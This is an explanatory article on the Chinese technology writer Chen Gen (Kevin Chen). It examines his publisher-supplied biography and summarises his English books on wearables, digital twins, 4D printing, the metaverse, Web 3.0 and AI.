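# Chen Gen (陈根): Career and Books of a Chinese Technology Writer

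## Chen Gen's career and media work, as publishers report them

Chen Gen (陈根) is a Chinese writer of popular books about technology. Royal Collins, a Montreal publisher, publishes the English editions under the name Kevin Chen. They cover wearable devices, 4D printing (3D printing of objects designed to change shape or function over time), artificial intelligence and the metaverse (a lasting, shared virtual world where people meet, work and trade). Royal Collins describes Chen as a writer and scholar with posts at universities in the United States, Britain and China, and as a commentator for several large Chinese media organisations.

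Nearly all of this account of Chen's career comes from one short author biography that a publisher supplies to booksellers. Authors often write such biographies themselves, and booksellers generally reprint them without checking. Royal Collins uses the biography on its page for Chen's *The Rise of ChatGPT*. Booksellers and distributors reprint it, with small changes, for Chen's *4D Printing*, *The Future of 4D Printing* and *Metaverse* (2023), and the German bookseller Hugendubel uses it for a book on wearable technology. Because the five versions share most of their wording, their agreement on a point does not independently confirm it.

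### The two names

The biography for *4D Printing* opens with "Mr. Kevin Chen, or Chen Gen", which shows that the two names belong to one writer. The other four versions use only "Kevin Chen", but they list the same posts at Columbia University and Peking University, the same five media outlets and the same book subjects, so they almost certainly describe the same person.

Other people share both names. The writer is not the battery researcher described in Central South University's *陈根*, the infectious disease specialist described in Lanzhou University's *陈根* (2021), or the Taiwanese novelist Kevin Chen (陳思宏), who wrote *Ghost Town*.

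### The academic posts

Royal Collins credits Chen with positions as a visiting scholar at Columbia, a postdoctoral scholar at a university that varies from one version to another, and an "invited course professor" at Peking University.

A visiting scholar is a guest researcher, usually for a limited time and without a permanent post. Typically a department or professor agrees to host the visitor, and the visitor's employer, a grant or the visitor pays the costs. Visits can last from a few weeks to a year or more. The title therefore shows that someone at Columbia was willing to host Chen, but not what Chen worked on there or for how long.

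The postdoctoral post is the more substantial claim. Such a post is a temporary research job that normally follows a doctorate, so the title implies that Chen has one. Yet none of the five versions mentions a degree, a field of study, a department or the dates of the post. By contrast, Central South University's CV for the other Chen Gen, the battery researcher, gives the department of his postdoctoral post (chemical engineering, at the University of California, Los Angeles) and its months (June 2016 to March 2018). That is enough detail for anyone to ask the department about it. Biographies on book jackets are short, so the gaps do not count against Chen, but they make the claim hard to check.

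"Invited course professor" is not a standard academic rank in English and is probably a translation from Chinese. It most naturally means that Peking University, or one programme within it, invited Chen to teach all or part of a course. The course might have been for degree students or one of the fee-paying executive courses that Chinese universities also run. Either way, "professor" would describe a teaching engagement and would not imply a permanent chair.

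The author biography is the only evidence for all three posts. A staff page, an old university directory, a course listing or a research paper giving Chen's affiliation would strengthen the evidence for any of them.

### Boston or Cambridge

The versions differ on where Chen held the postdoctoral post, and on whether the academic posts belong to the present or the past.

| Biography | Postdoctoral post | Tense used for the academic posts |
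|---|---|---|
| *4D Printing* | Boston University | Present |
| *The Rise of ChatGPT* | University of Cambridge | Present |
| *The Future of 4D Printing* | University of Cambridge | Present |
| Hugendubel, for a book on wearable technology | University of Cambridge | Present |
| *Metaverse* | "Cambridge" | Past |

Publication dates give only limited help in dating the biographies. *Metaverse* came out on June 1, 2023, and *The Rise of ChatGPT* can't have come out before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the Cambridge wording dates from roughly 2023 or later. The Boston wording is harder to date, because a bookseller can replace a biography at any time after a book comes out or leave an old one in place for years.

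Chen may have held two postdoctoral posts, as many researchers do, and named only one in each version. Alternatively, Royal Collins may have corrected a mistake, or an editor may have introduced one. The version for *Metaverse* has only "Cambridge", which is also the name of the city in Massachusetts across the river from Boston, so someone could have confused the two places, though this is a guess. Nothing in the biographies favors one explanation over another.

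The difference in tense may matter less than it seems. Taken literally, the present-tense versions mean that Chen held posts in New York, at Peking University and in either Boston or Cambridge, all at the same time. That would be very unusual, so the sentence is more likely a list of affiliations from different years. A copy editor also seems to have revised the version for *Metaverse*, dropping the "Mr." and changing "has currently taken up residence in Hong Kong" to "currently lives in Hong Kong". The same editor could have put the academic posts in the past tense so that the sentence made sense, without having learned that any post had ended. None of these versions is reliable evidence that Chen belongs to one of the universities today.

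### Newspapers, television and web portals

According to Royal Collins, Chen "has served as a special commentator and columnist" for *People's Daily*, CCTV, China Business Network, Sina, NetEase and "many other" outlets. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the ruling Communist Party's Central Committee, and CCTV is the state-run national television broadcaster. China Business Network is an English name for Yicai, a financial news group based in Shanghai. Sina and NetEase are commercial internet companies whose portals publish news alongside a large amount of writing by outside contributors.

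Both job titles can describe very different kinds and amounts of work. "Special commentator" is probably a translation of *teyue pinglunyuan* (特约评论员), a common Chinese title for an outsider whom an editor or producer invites to give an opinion. It is not a staff job, and it could cover a single appearance or years of regular ones. A newspaper columnist normally writes a regular piece commissioned by an editor. NetEase, however, also lets writers open accounts and post their own articles, which they might reasonably call a column.

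The biography lists both titles and all five outlets in one phrase, so it is unclear whether Chen had a regular column in *People's Daily*, for example, or commented there once and wrote mostly for the portals. It includes no column titles, programme names or dates. The five outlets appear in the same order in every version, which suggests that nobody has revised this part since it was first used.

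All of the claims about media work therefore rest on the biography alone. They should be easier to check than the academic posts, since newspaper columns normally carry a name and a date. For now, the claims show only that Chen's publisher reports that he has commented and written for these outlets. The phrase "has served" could describe current work or work that ended long ago, so it does not establish that he held a role at any of them in 2025 or 2026.

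### Fields of interest

According to the biography, Chen has written "several monographs" on finance, science and technology, real estate, medical treatment and industrial design. In English, a monograph is usually a specialist study written for other scholars, but the publisher recommends *4D Printing* to "future technical researchers and the public" and *Metaverse* to people interested in technology, futurism and the internet. "Monograph" here seems to mean just a book on one subject. None of the five English titles is mainly about finance, property or industrial design, so the books on those subjects are presumably in Chinese.

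In *Kevin Chen*, a short first-person profile on the online book marketplace AbeBooks, Chen gives a narrower list of main research interests: frontier technology, frontier medicine, the internet, "smart wear", digital twins (computer models of physical objects or processes, kept up to date with data from them), artificial intelligence, 4D printing and the metaverse. This list leaves out finance, property and industrial design, and is close to the subjects of the English books.

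The profile also describes Chen's career differently from the publisher's biography. Chen calls himself "a technology writer with influence in China's cutting-edge technology field" and mentions no university or media outlet. He says a few of his works are bestsellers in China but gives no titles, sales figures or bestseller list, so his own word is the only support for the claim. In the version on AbeBooks's British site, he says he is from Hong Kong, while in the otherwise identical version on its American site, he is "from Australia".

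Chen writes in the profile that he is now "concerned with the advancement of technology and its impact on human beings", where "concerned" probably means interested rather than worried. He calls the technology, policy and "ecology" of artificial intelligence a crucial question for the whole world, and urges readers to "actively embrace the spring that technology brings to humanity".

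## Books on wearable devices, digital twins and 4D printing

On June 30, 2021, Royal Collins published four English books by Chen: *Wearable Technology*, *Wearable Medical Technologies*, *Digital Twin* and *4D Printing*. They total 1,022 pages, so they are probably translations of work that Chen wrote in Chinese over several years. A later book, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2023), is almost certainly a translation, since Texas A&M University's library lists Daniel McRyan as its translator. The author biography also credits Chen with books on finance and property, but the dated English books do not show when he began writing about technology, because the earliest of them are already on that subject.

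In 2024 Royal Collins published further books on three of the subjects: *The Digital Twin 2.0*, *Wearable Technology: From Basics to Advanced Applications* and *The Future of 4D Printing*.

| Book | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Twin* | June 30, 2021 | 324 |
| *Wearable Technology* | June 30, 2021 | 232 |
| *4D Printing* | June 30, 2021 | 228 |
| *Wearable Medical Technologies* | June 30, 2021 | 238 |
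| *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* | 2023 | 256 |
| *The Digital Twin 2.0* | March 31, 2024 | 244 |
| *Wearable Technology: From Basics to Advanced Applications* | August 15, 2024 | 200 |
| *The Future of 4D Printing* | August 15, 2024 | 228 |

Royal Collins seems to have planned the 2024 books as a set, judging by their ISBNs. The 2021 books *Digital Twin*, *Wearable Technology* and *4D Printing* have consecutive numbers, and so do their 2024 successors, in the same order of subject. The 2024 books may therefore be revised versions of the earlier ones, although Royal Collins does not describe any of them as a new edition.

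Booksellers print the Boston University version of Chen's biography with all four 2021 books and the Cambridge version with the later ones. Royal Collins probably changed the wording between the two batches.

### Wearable devices and how to profit from them

In *Wearable Technology*, Chen writes about the business model for wearable devices, which, according to Royal Collins, "has been in a state of confusion" since the idea of such devices became popular. Royal Collins says many companies do not know how they will become profitable.

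That is a fair description of China around 2014. In March 2014 *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the government's main planning agency had made wearables a priority for support. By September 2013 investors had made more than 30 venture investments in Chinese wearables, and Huawei, Lenovo, Xiaomi and many others had products on sale or on the way. The newspaper forecast that shipments could pass 40 million devices by 2015, in a market worth 11.5 billion yuan. That works out to less than 290 yuan per device, or under $50 at the time.

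At that price a maker earns little from each sale, but has to pay for the app, the servers and customer support for as long as the buyer uses the device. Many buyers lose interest within months and never buy a replacement. Even a famous brand can get into trouble this way. The American company Fitbit sold tens of millions of fitness trackers, yet lost money every year from 2016 to 2019, and Google bought it in January 2021.

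Royal Collins does not name the business models that Chen discusses, but the main options are well known. A company can charge a high price for the device, as Apple does, which requires a strong brand. It can sell the device cheaply and charge a monthly fee for analysing the data, which works only if customers keep finding the analysis worth the fee. It can also sell to employers or insurers, who hope that healthier people will cost them less. Some companies make money from the data, at the risk of losing their customers' trust.

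In *Wearable Medical Technologies*, Chen applies the argument to medicine. Royal Collins describes health care as "in need of overall reform" and as the field where wearables will work best. A healthy person may tire of counting steps, but a hospital or insurer has a lasting reason to pay for a device that detects an irregular heartbeat or saves a patient a visit. Shops in Shenzhen gave some early evidence of demand, telling *Science and Technology Daily* that, apart from smart watches, wristbands and other health devices sold best.

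Medicine is a slow market to enter, however. A company that wants doctors to act on its devices' readings usually has to prove the readings are accurate and get regulatory approval, and hospital staff need time to review them. Chen gives such difficulties some attention, with one of the ten chapters covering the "development bottleneck" of wearable medical technology. Other chapters cover the state of medical care, the forces driving the market, the companies involved, case studies, personal health devices and business models.

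The 2024 book on wearables seems to be a more general introduction. Royal Collins says it covers the history and types of wearable devices, the principles behind them, and their uses in health care, fitness and fashion. The publisher's description does not mention business models, the whole subject of the 2021 description. A book-rating site lists the two as editions of one work, but the descriptions have so little in common that the 2024 book is more likely either a separate work or Chen's heavy rewrite of the earlier one.

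### Digital twins

Engineers have long used computer simulations to test a design before anyone builds it. A digital twin instead represents one particular object, such as a pump in a certain factory, and changes as the object changes. Two pumps of the same model might start with identical twins, but the twins would become different as one pump wore out faster than the other.

The process runs in a loop. Sensors on the machine measure temperature, vibration or pressure and send the readings to the model. Software compares the readings with the model's predictions and adjusts the model until the two agree. Engineers then run the model forward to see the effect of, for example, slowing the machine down or putting off a repair. The engineers or an automatic control system choose an option, and the sensors record the result. Zhu Yashu and Hu Xing (2024), in a report on the Chinese digital twin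 industry for Tsinghua University, stress that the data must flow in both directions and in real time.

Digital twins are commonly used for maintenance. A factory that services its machines on a fixed schedule replaces some parts too early and others too late. The consultancy Deloitte explains in *Digital twins* that, with live data from each machine, a company can find faults before they cause a breakdown and adjust its maintenance plans.

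In *How digital twins are driving the future of business*, the software company SAP describes Tata Steel Nederland's digital twin of a steel ladle, the large vessel that carries molten metal through the plant at up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). The metal cools on the way by an amount that depends on the ladle's condition, its lining and the recipe for the steel. Workers have to reheat the metal if they underestimate the heat loss, and they waste fuel if they overestimate it.

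A digital twin can calculate how much the metal will cool, so workers don't have to guess. Suppose one ladle has stood empty and its lining is cold, while another has just delivered a load. The model might predict that the metal will lose 40 degrees in the cold ladle and 25 in the warm one (these temperatures are invented for illustration). Workers could then use the warm ladle first, or save fuel by starting with metal 15 degrees cooler. If the metal arrives colder than predicted, the software corrects the model, which should improve the next prediction.

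A digital twin's accuracy depends on its data and its model. A faulty sensor can make a working machine appear faulty, and a model fitted to normal operation may fail in unusual conditions, which is often when engineers need it most. A textbook from Tsinghua University Press similarly criticises older fault-prediction systems for relying mainly on data from equipment in ideal conditions. Digital twins still need data from unusual conditions, even though constant updating is supposed to solve this problem.

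*Digital Twin* (Chen, 2021) covers the technology, its role in Industry 4.0 (the use of networked machines, sensors and data to run factories), its use in cities and elsewhere, case studies, and the challenges ahead. The last topic Royal Collins lists is "the digital economic production policy", probably a clumsy translation of a Chinese phrase for industrial policy (government support for chosen industries). The topic belongs in a book for Chinese readers, since Zhu and Hu count policy support among the reasons for the industry's rapid growth in China.

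Royal Collins also calls digital twins "an entirely new discipline", which is an exaggeration. The Tsinghua textbook traces the idea to a course that Michael Grieves taught at the University of Michigan in 2003, 18 years before Chen's book came out in English. According to Zhu and Hu, the technology originated in the American space and defence industries, and General Electric was the first to use it in industrial production.

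Royal Collins advertises *The Digital Twin 2.0* as covering a "next generation" of the technology, with real-time simulation, prediction and "AI-driven insights". Prediction was already a standard reason to build a digital twin before 2021, so artificial intelligence is the only clear addition. The new book also seems to give more space to business strategy, and it is 80 pages shorter.

In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Chen places these changes in a longer history. He writes that steam power, electricity and information technology each brought about an industrial revolution, and that a fourth is beginning with artificial intelligence, quantum communication, biotechnology and virtual reality. His idea is much broader than Industry 4.0, which is about factories. It also covers farming, transport and government, and the political and social systems he expects the new technologies to reshape.

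### 4D printing

A 3D printer builds an object in layers, and the object keeps its shape. In 4D printing, the fourth dimension is time. The designer combines materials that react differently to a trigger, so the finished object later changes shape without a motor or a person to bend it. *What is 4D printing?*, by the consultancy PwC, gives the example of a printer that sets sections of hydrogel, a soft material that absorbs water, into an otherwise rigid structure.

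The simplest case is a flat strip with gel on one side and stiff plastic on the other. In water the gel swells and tries to grow longer, while the plastic stays the same length. Since the two are stuck together, the strip has to curl, with the gel on the outside of the curve. For two layers of equal thickness and stiffness, the radius of the curve is approximately

R = 2h / 3s

where h is the thickness of the whole strip and s is the fraction by which the gel would lengthen if it were free. A strip 2 millimetres thick, with gel that would grow by 10 percent, curls to a radius of about 13 millimetres. Real gels are much softer than plastic, which complicates the calculation, but designers can still work backwards from the shape they want. If they put strips like this along the fold lines of a flat sheet, the sheet can fold itself into a box.

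Besides water, Rupinder Singh's technical collection *4D Printing: Fundamentals and Applications* (2022) covers temperature, electric current, light and sound as triggers. Heat works well with shape-memory plastics, which soften when warm. Someone warms the printed object, bends it into a temporary shape and cools it until it sets. When it warms up again, it returns to its printed shape.

The main difficulty is size, because water takes about four times as long to soak through a gel twice as thick. If it soaks through a 1-millimetre layer in ten minutes, it would take more than two months to soak through a solid 10-centimetre block. Designers can use many thin strips instead, but thin strips of soft gel cannot lift much weight. A small medical device that unfolds inside the body is therefore more realistic than a building that assembles itself.

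Much of Chen's *4D Printing: Transforming the Future Business Ecology* seems to be about the technology's consequences. Chen explains what 4D printing is and how to do it, then discusses its effects on design, manufacturing and energy use, the legal and intellectual property questions, and the changes it could bring to society, to China "and even the earth". The legal questions are real. If a printed part folds the wrong way and injures someone, for example, the fault could lie with the designer, the maker of the material or the owner of the printer. The claims about society and the earth are far more speculative, because 4D printing was still mostly a laboratory technology in 2021.

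The table of contents of *The Future of 4D Printing* lists chapters on the concept, the material, "lifestyle", life, the military, commerce, "the maker" and ethics, followed by two on the future and an afterword. Royal Collins mentions uses of 4D printing in health care, construction, fashion and aerospace.

The 2024 book has separate chapters on materials, military uses and ethics. Royal Collins mentions none of these topics in its description of the 2021 book, but the description is short, so the earlier book may cover them too. Both books have 228 pages, and Royal Collins does not explain how they differ. The 2024 book may also be less current than its publication date suggests. A librarian created its catalogue record in June 2023, more than a year before publication, so the book was already in preparation by then.

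### Readers, method and outlook

Chen writes more for people who want to understand a technology or make money from it than for those who build it. Royal Collins recommends the books to business leaders, technology enthusiasts, students and "curious minds". The 2021 book on wearables is the most clearly commercial, with its promise of "greater business value".

The method is also much the same from book to book. Chen explains a technology, goes through the industries that might use it, and ends with obstacles and forecasts. In *Digital Twin*, according to Royal Collins, he uses many cases "to analyze the theory". Royal Collins does not mention any experiments or data of Chen's own, so these are most likely surveys of other people's work. The range of subjects points the same way. The bookseller Tertulia also lists books by Kevin Chen on quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and the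 Starlink satellites, and few people could do original research in all of these fields. (The list needs some care, as it also includes the novelist's *Ghost Town*.)

A survey of this kind can help a manager decide whether a technology deserves attention. How much it helps depends on how well the author separates what already works from what may work one day. The publisher's descriptions are little help in judging that, because they are written to sell the books.

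Chen is openly optimistic, and he ends his AbeBooks profile with the words "Rooted in technology, embrace the future!" He also discusses bottlenecks in medical wearables, challenges facing digital twins, and law and ethics in 4D printing, but he seems to treat these more as problems to solve on the way to adoption than as reasons to doubt it will happen.

### Reviews and library copies

These books have received very little independent comment. The closest thing to a review is an October 2025 book-club post about *Wearable Medical Technologies* in the newsletter CyberMaterial. It praises the book as "a clear and organized exploration" that introduces both the promise of the technology and its practical challenges. This is mild praise from a general newsletter and doesn't establish whether the medical content is accurate. Neither of the books called *Wearable Technology* has any ratings on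 the book-rating site.

According to an online advertisement for *The Future of 4D Printing*, "leading research libraries worldwide" have "adopted" the book, including those of Yale, New York University and Texas A&M. The Texas A&M catalogue does list it, and the university's Evans Library also has the 2024 *Wearable Technology* on its shelves. But "adopted" seems to mean only that the libraries have a copy. Large university libraries buy many thousands of books a year, often through standing orders with suppliers, so a book can reach the shelf without any specialist having read it.

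## Books on the metaverse, Web 3.0 and artificial intelligence

Chen's English books on virtual worlds and artificial intelligence came out between June 2023 and August 2024, as public attention was moving from the metaverse to AI. Facebook had renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the metaverse, and investors were then putting large sums into virtual land and digital collectibles. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of the same companies and investors turned to AI. *Metaverse* therefore reached English readers rather late, while the AI books arrived as interest in AI was growing.

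### *Metaverse*

Royal Collins published Chen's *Metaverse* on June 1, 2023, in a translation by Daniel McRyan, who also translated *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The main text takes up 210 pages and the references only two, so the book is probably explanatory and draws on fairly few sources.

According to Royal Collins, Chen offers "a framework and set of guidelines" for the metaverse and regards it as the web "connecting the dots" in the internet era. The publisher does not list the guidelines. Today someone might meet colleagues on one site, play a game on another and shop on a third, with a separate account for each. In a metaverse, the same digital character could walk from the meeting to the shop and pay with the same money. Virtual reality headsets would surround the user with this world, and augmented reality would lay parts of it over the user's real surroundings. Chen believes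 these technologies and AI are already bringing the real and virtual worlds together.

People who trade in a shared world need money and some way to prove what they own. Chen proposes an economic system based on blockchain, a record of transactions that is stored on many computers and is hard to alter. In an ordinary online game, the company that runs it keeps the only list of who owns what. The company can change the list, and if it closes the game, the players lose everything they bought.

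With a blockchain, a sale would work roughly as follows. A designer creates a virtual jacket and records a token for it, an entry in the shared record that names the current owner. To sell the jacket, the designer signs a transfer with a private key, a secret number only the owner should have. The network's computers check the signature and add the transfer to a new block. Each block contains a short code calculated from the block before it, so if someone later changes an old sale, the codes no longer match and the other computers reject the altered version.

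This protects the record of ownership, but it does not make the jacket usable in another virtual world. A second world can read the token and still be unable to display the jacket, because its developers use different software and differently shaped characters. Competing developers would have to agree on common formats, and a company that sells its own jackets has little reason to do so. A blockchain cannot make them agree, so Chen's proposal addresses only part of the problem of connecting virtual worlds.

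The proposal also faces a legal obstacle in China. The government supports blockchain as a technology, but in September 2021 the central bank declared cryptocurrency trading illegal. Chinese companies instead sold "digital collectibles", usually for ordinary money and with limits on resale. In a metaverse economy on those terms, people could prove they owned something but could not trade it freely. Hong Kong, where Chen lives, according to his publisher, allows licensed cryptocurrency exchanges. Royal Collins says Chen analyses the advantages and "potential disadvantages" of the metaverse, but does not say whether the Chinese ban is among them.

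### *Web 3.0*

The usual history of the web has three stages. In the first, most people only read web pages. In the second, they also posted their own material, mainly on platforms owned by a few large companies. Web 3.0 is a proposed third stage, in which blockchains would take over some of the work of those platforms. *Web 3.0* (Chen, 2024) introduces the idea in 200 pages, covering blockchain technology, decentralised applications and the "token economy". Royal Collins published the book on August 15, 2024, and recommends it to anyone who wants to understand "the future of digital innovation".

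A decentralised application, or dApp, is a program whose main rules are stored on a blockchain. Many computers run the same published program and must produce the same result, whereas an ordinary banking app relies on the bank's own computers to process each request. The user has no account with a company and approves each action with a private key.

Lending is a common example. Suppose a borrower locks up cryptocurrency worth $2,000 to borrow $1,000, and the program requires security worth at least 150 percent of the loan. If the cryptocurrency falls below $1,500, the program lets other users repay the debt and take the security at a discount. Nobody checks the borrower's income, so people without a credit history can use the service. However, a borrower who needs another week to pay can't get an extension, and the computers will carry out any mistake in the program. The program also needs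 the current price from a source outside the blockchain, and a thief who can distort that price can sometimes empty the fund.

Tokens can serve as money in such a system, as a ticket to a service, or as votes on how to run it. They also give people a reason to join early. A new social network is of little use while it has few members, but early members who receive tokens from the founders profit if the network grows.

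People may then join only for profit. In the game Axie Infinity, players earned tokens by fighting with cartoon creatures, and in 2021 some people in the Philippines treated it as a job. The game produced tokens much faster than players spent them. The token's price depended on new players arriving, and it fell by about 99 percent within a year of its peak.

Royal Collins says Chen examines what a decentralised internet would mean for privacy, data control and digital identity. The publisher expects a "more open, secure, and user-centric" internet and a "more equitable and participatory" digital world. The case for this is strongest for identity. Websites that must check that a customer is over 18 now often ask for a copy of a passport, which also reveals the customer's name and date of birth. Under a decentralised system, a government office could give the customer a signed digital certificate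 to keep on a phone. The customer would send the website only proof of being over 18, and the website would check the signature without contacting the office.

Privacy is a harder problem because anyone can read a public blockchain. Users appear under addresses, which are long strings of characters, instead of names. Once someone connects an address to a person, perhaps through a single purchase, they can see every other payment from it. The history is designed to be nearly impossible to delete, although European law often gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Developers can avoid much of this by keeping personal data off the blockchain, but they then need to store it elsewhere, often on a company's server.

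Users who control their own data also risk losing it. A bank can reset a forgotten password, but someone who loses a private key usually loses everything it protects. Many people therefore pay a company to look after their keys, which brings back the kind of intermediary that Web 3.0 was supposed to remove. The claim about equality is even weaker, because where each token carries one vote, the people who bought the most tokens make the decisions.

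### The metaverse and Web 3.0 since then

Neither idea has developed as its supporters hoped. *The rise of web3 and the Metaverse* (Kshetri, 2025) describes the "rise and fall" of both and looks to competing technologies and investors' reactions for an explanation. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division lost $17.7 billion in 2024. The most successful part of Web 3.0 has been the stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar or another currency. The United States passed a law on stablecoins in July 2025. They are useful for payments, but the issuer is normally a single company, so they are a long way from a decentralised internet.

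Research on the metaverse continues, and some of it is more practical. *MetaConstructs* (Chowdhary, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) connects the metaverse with digital twins, the subject of two of Chen's other books. A virtual copy of a factory is useful to its engineers even if nobody else uses it, so this kind of metaverse can succeed without hundreds of millions of users.

### *Artificial Intelligence: Risks, Rewards, and the Future*

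Royal Collins published *Artificial Intelligence* on the same day as *Metaverse*. The 208-page general introduction explains how AI works and how it is changing transport, logistics, medicine, scientific research and urban planning (Chen, 2023). Companies and governments were already using AI in most of these fields before ChatGPT, to predict demand, read medical scans or control traffic. Royal Collins does not mention chatbots in its description of the book. ChatGPT had been available for only six months when the book came out, so Chen may well have finished the original text before ChatGPT's release.

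Some of these uses may no longer seem like AI to readers. According to *Hello, AI*, an introductory textbook from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, route planning was once a leading topic in AI research but became "ordinary software" when everyone used it. The same happened to spell-checking and voice input.

The title mentions risks as well as rewards, but it is not clear which risks Chen has in mind. Royal Collins refers only to "perceived and real dangers that may be hidden in the technology", which implies that only some fears about AI are justified, but it does not specify which. The fields that Royal Collins lists suggest some familiar risks. A system for reading scans may work less well for patients unlike those in its training data, and traffic cameras can also be used to follow people. The publisher's description does not show whether Chen discusses these examples.

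The more unusual part of the book is a "blueprint" for cooperation between China and the United States. Chen argues that AI can help produce a "win-win situation" for the two countries. This was a hopeful position in 2023. In October 2022 the American government had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, largely because it feared China would use them to build better weapons.

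Whether a win-win situation is possible depends a good deal on how AI is used. If Chinese researchers train a system that detects cancer earlier, American patients can benefit without any loss to Chinese ones. In a military contest, one country's advantage is the other's disadvantage, and the same chips can serve medical and military purposes. A plan for cooperation therefore needs a way to share medical or scientific work without helping the other side's army. Royal Collins does not explain how Chen's plan would do this. The two governments later agreed on one narrow point when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

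### *The Rise of ChatGPT*

Royal Collins published Chen's *The Rise of ChatGPT: An Insight into the Next Era of AI* on September 30, 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. It may be a translation of the Chinese book *ChatGPT：读懂人工智能新纪元* ("ChatGPT: Understanding the New Era of Artificial Intelligence"), whose title is close in meaning to the English subtitle, but Royal Collins does not name an original. If it is a translation, Chen must have written most of it in the first half of 2023. Because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, many Chinese readers would have been learning about a product they had never used. The Chinese company Baidu opened its own chatbot to the public only at the end of August 2023.

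The 216-page book covers three closely connected subjects: "powerful new chatbot technologies", the "looming specter of job displacement" and the danger that AI will make existing inequalities worse. To build a chatbot like ChatGPT, a company first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word or part of a word. People then compare sample answers, and the company trains the model further to give the kind they prefer. Because the finished program can draft a letter, summarise a report or write computer code, it can affect many office jobs at once. Earlier AI systems usually did one job each, so a company had to build a new one for every kind of work.

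How many jobs disappear depends on demand as well as on the technology. If customers want D pages of translation a day and each translator can finish p pages, the number of translators needed is

n = D / p

Ten translators who each finish 10 pages a day can meet a demand for 100 pages a day. If a chatbot writes the first draft and each translator can finish 20 pages, five people are enough. But translation also becomes cheaper, and if customers then order 200 pages a day, all ten translators keep their jobs. People who worry about mass unemployment tend to expect productivity to grow faster than demand. Those who worry less point to past inventions that made a product so cheap that the industry hired more workers.

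Inequality can grow even if nobody loses a job. Correcting a draft may take less skill than translating from the beginning, so an employer may be able to pay less for it. The savings then go to the employer, or to customers through lower prices. If five of the ten translators do lose their jobs, the effect on inequality depends largely on whether they can find other work at similar pay.

Royal Collins credits Chen with "a compelling vision for ensuring that artificial intelligence benefits us all", but its description does not say what he proposes or indicate whether he supports any of the main options, which were already familiar in 2023. A government can pay for retraining, which helps only if the new jobs last. It can tax the profits from AI and spend the money on public services or cash payments, although companies may move their profits abroad. It can also provide cheap access to AI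 in schools and small businesses, so that large companies aren't the only ones to gain. These policies differ greatly in cost and in who pays.

The book is best read as a view from 2023, when people used chatbots mainly to answer questions and write short texts. AI models can now carry out long pieces of work with little help, so the question about jobs has become more pressing and concerns whole projects as well as single drafts.

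### Chen's own view of AI

The AbeBooks profile is the best evidence of Chen's view in his own words. In it, he treats the technology, policy and "ecology" of AI as a question for the whole world. "Ecology" most likely stands for *shengtai* (生态), which Chinese business writers use for the network of companies, customers and regulators around a technology. On this reading, Chen is saying that AI raises questions about rules and business as well as engineering for every country, not that he is worried about its effects on the environment.

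He also wants people to "remain highly sensitive to the advancement of technology", where "sensitive" seems to mean alert, and to welcome what it brings. This is more cheerful than the publisher's "looming specter" of lost jobs, but someone can welcome AI and still think that governments need to share out its benefits. The difference may also reflect the publisher's interest in making a book about ChatGPT sound urgent. In the profile, Chen calls policy an important question but does not recommend any policy. He does not discuss whether AI systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, so his optimism does not show what he thinks about those risks.

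The profile is undated, but Chen lists the metaverse among his interests, which suggests that he wrote it in 2021 or later. Both of his English books on AI date from 2023. He may have changed his mind as AI has become more capable, so these texts can't show what he thinks of it in 2026.
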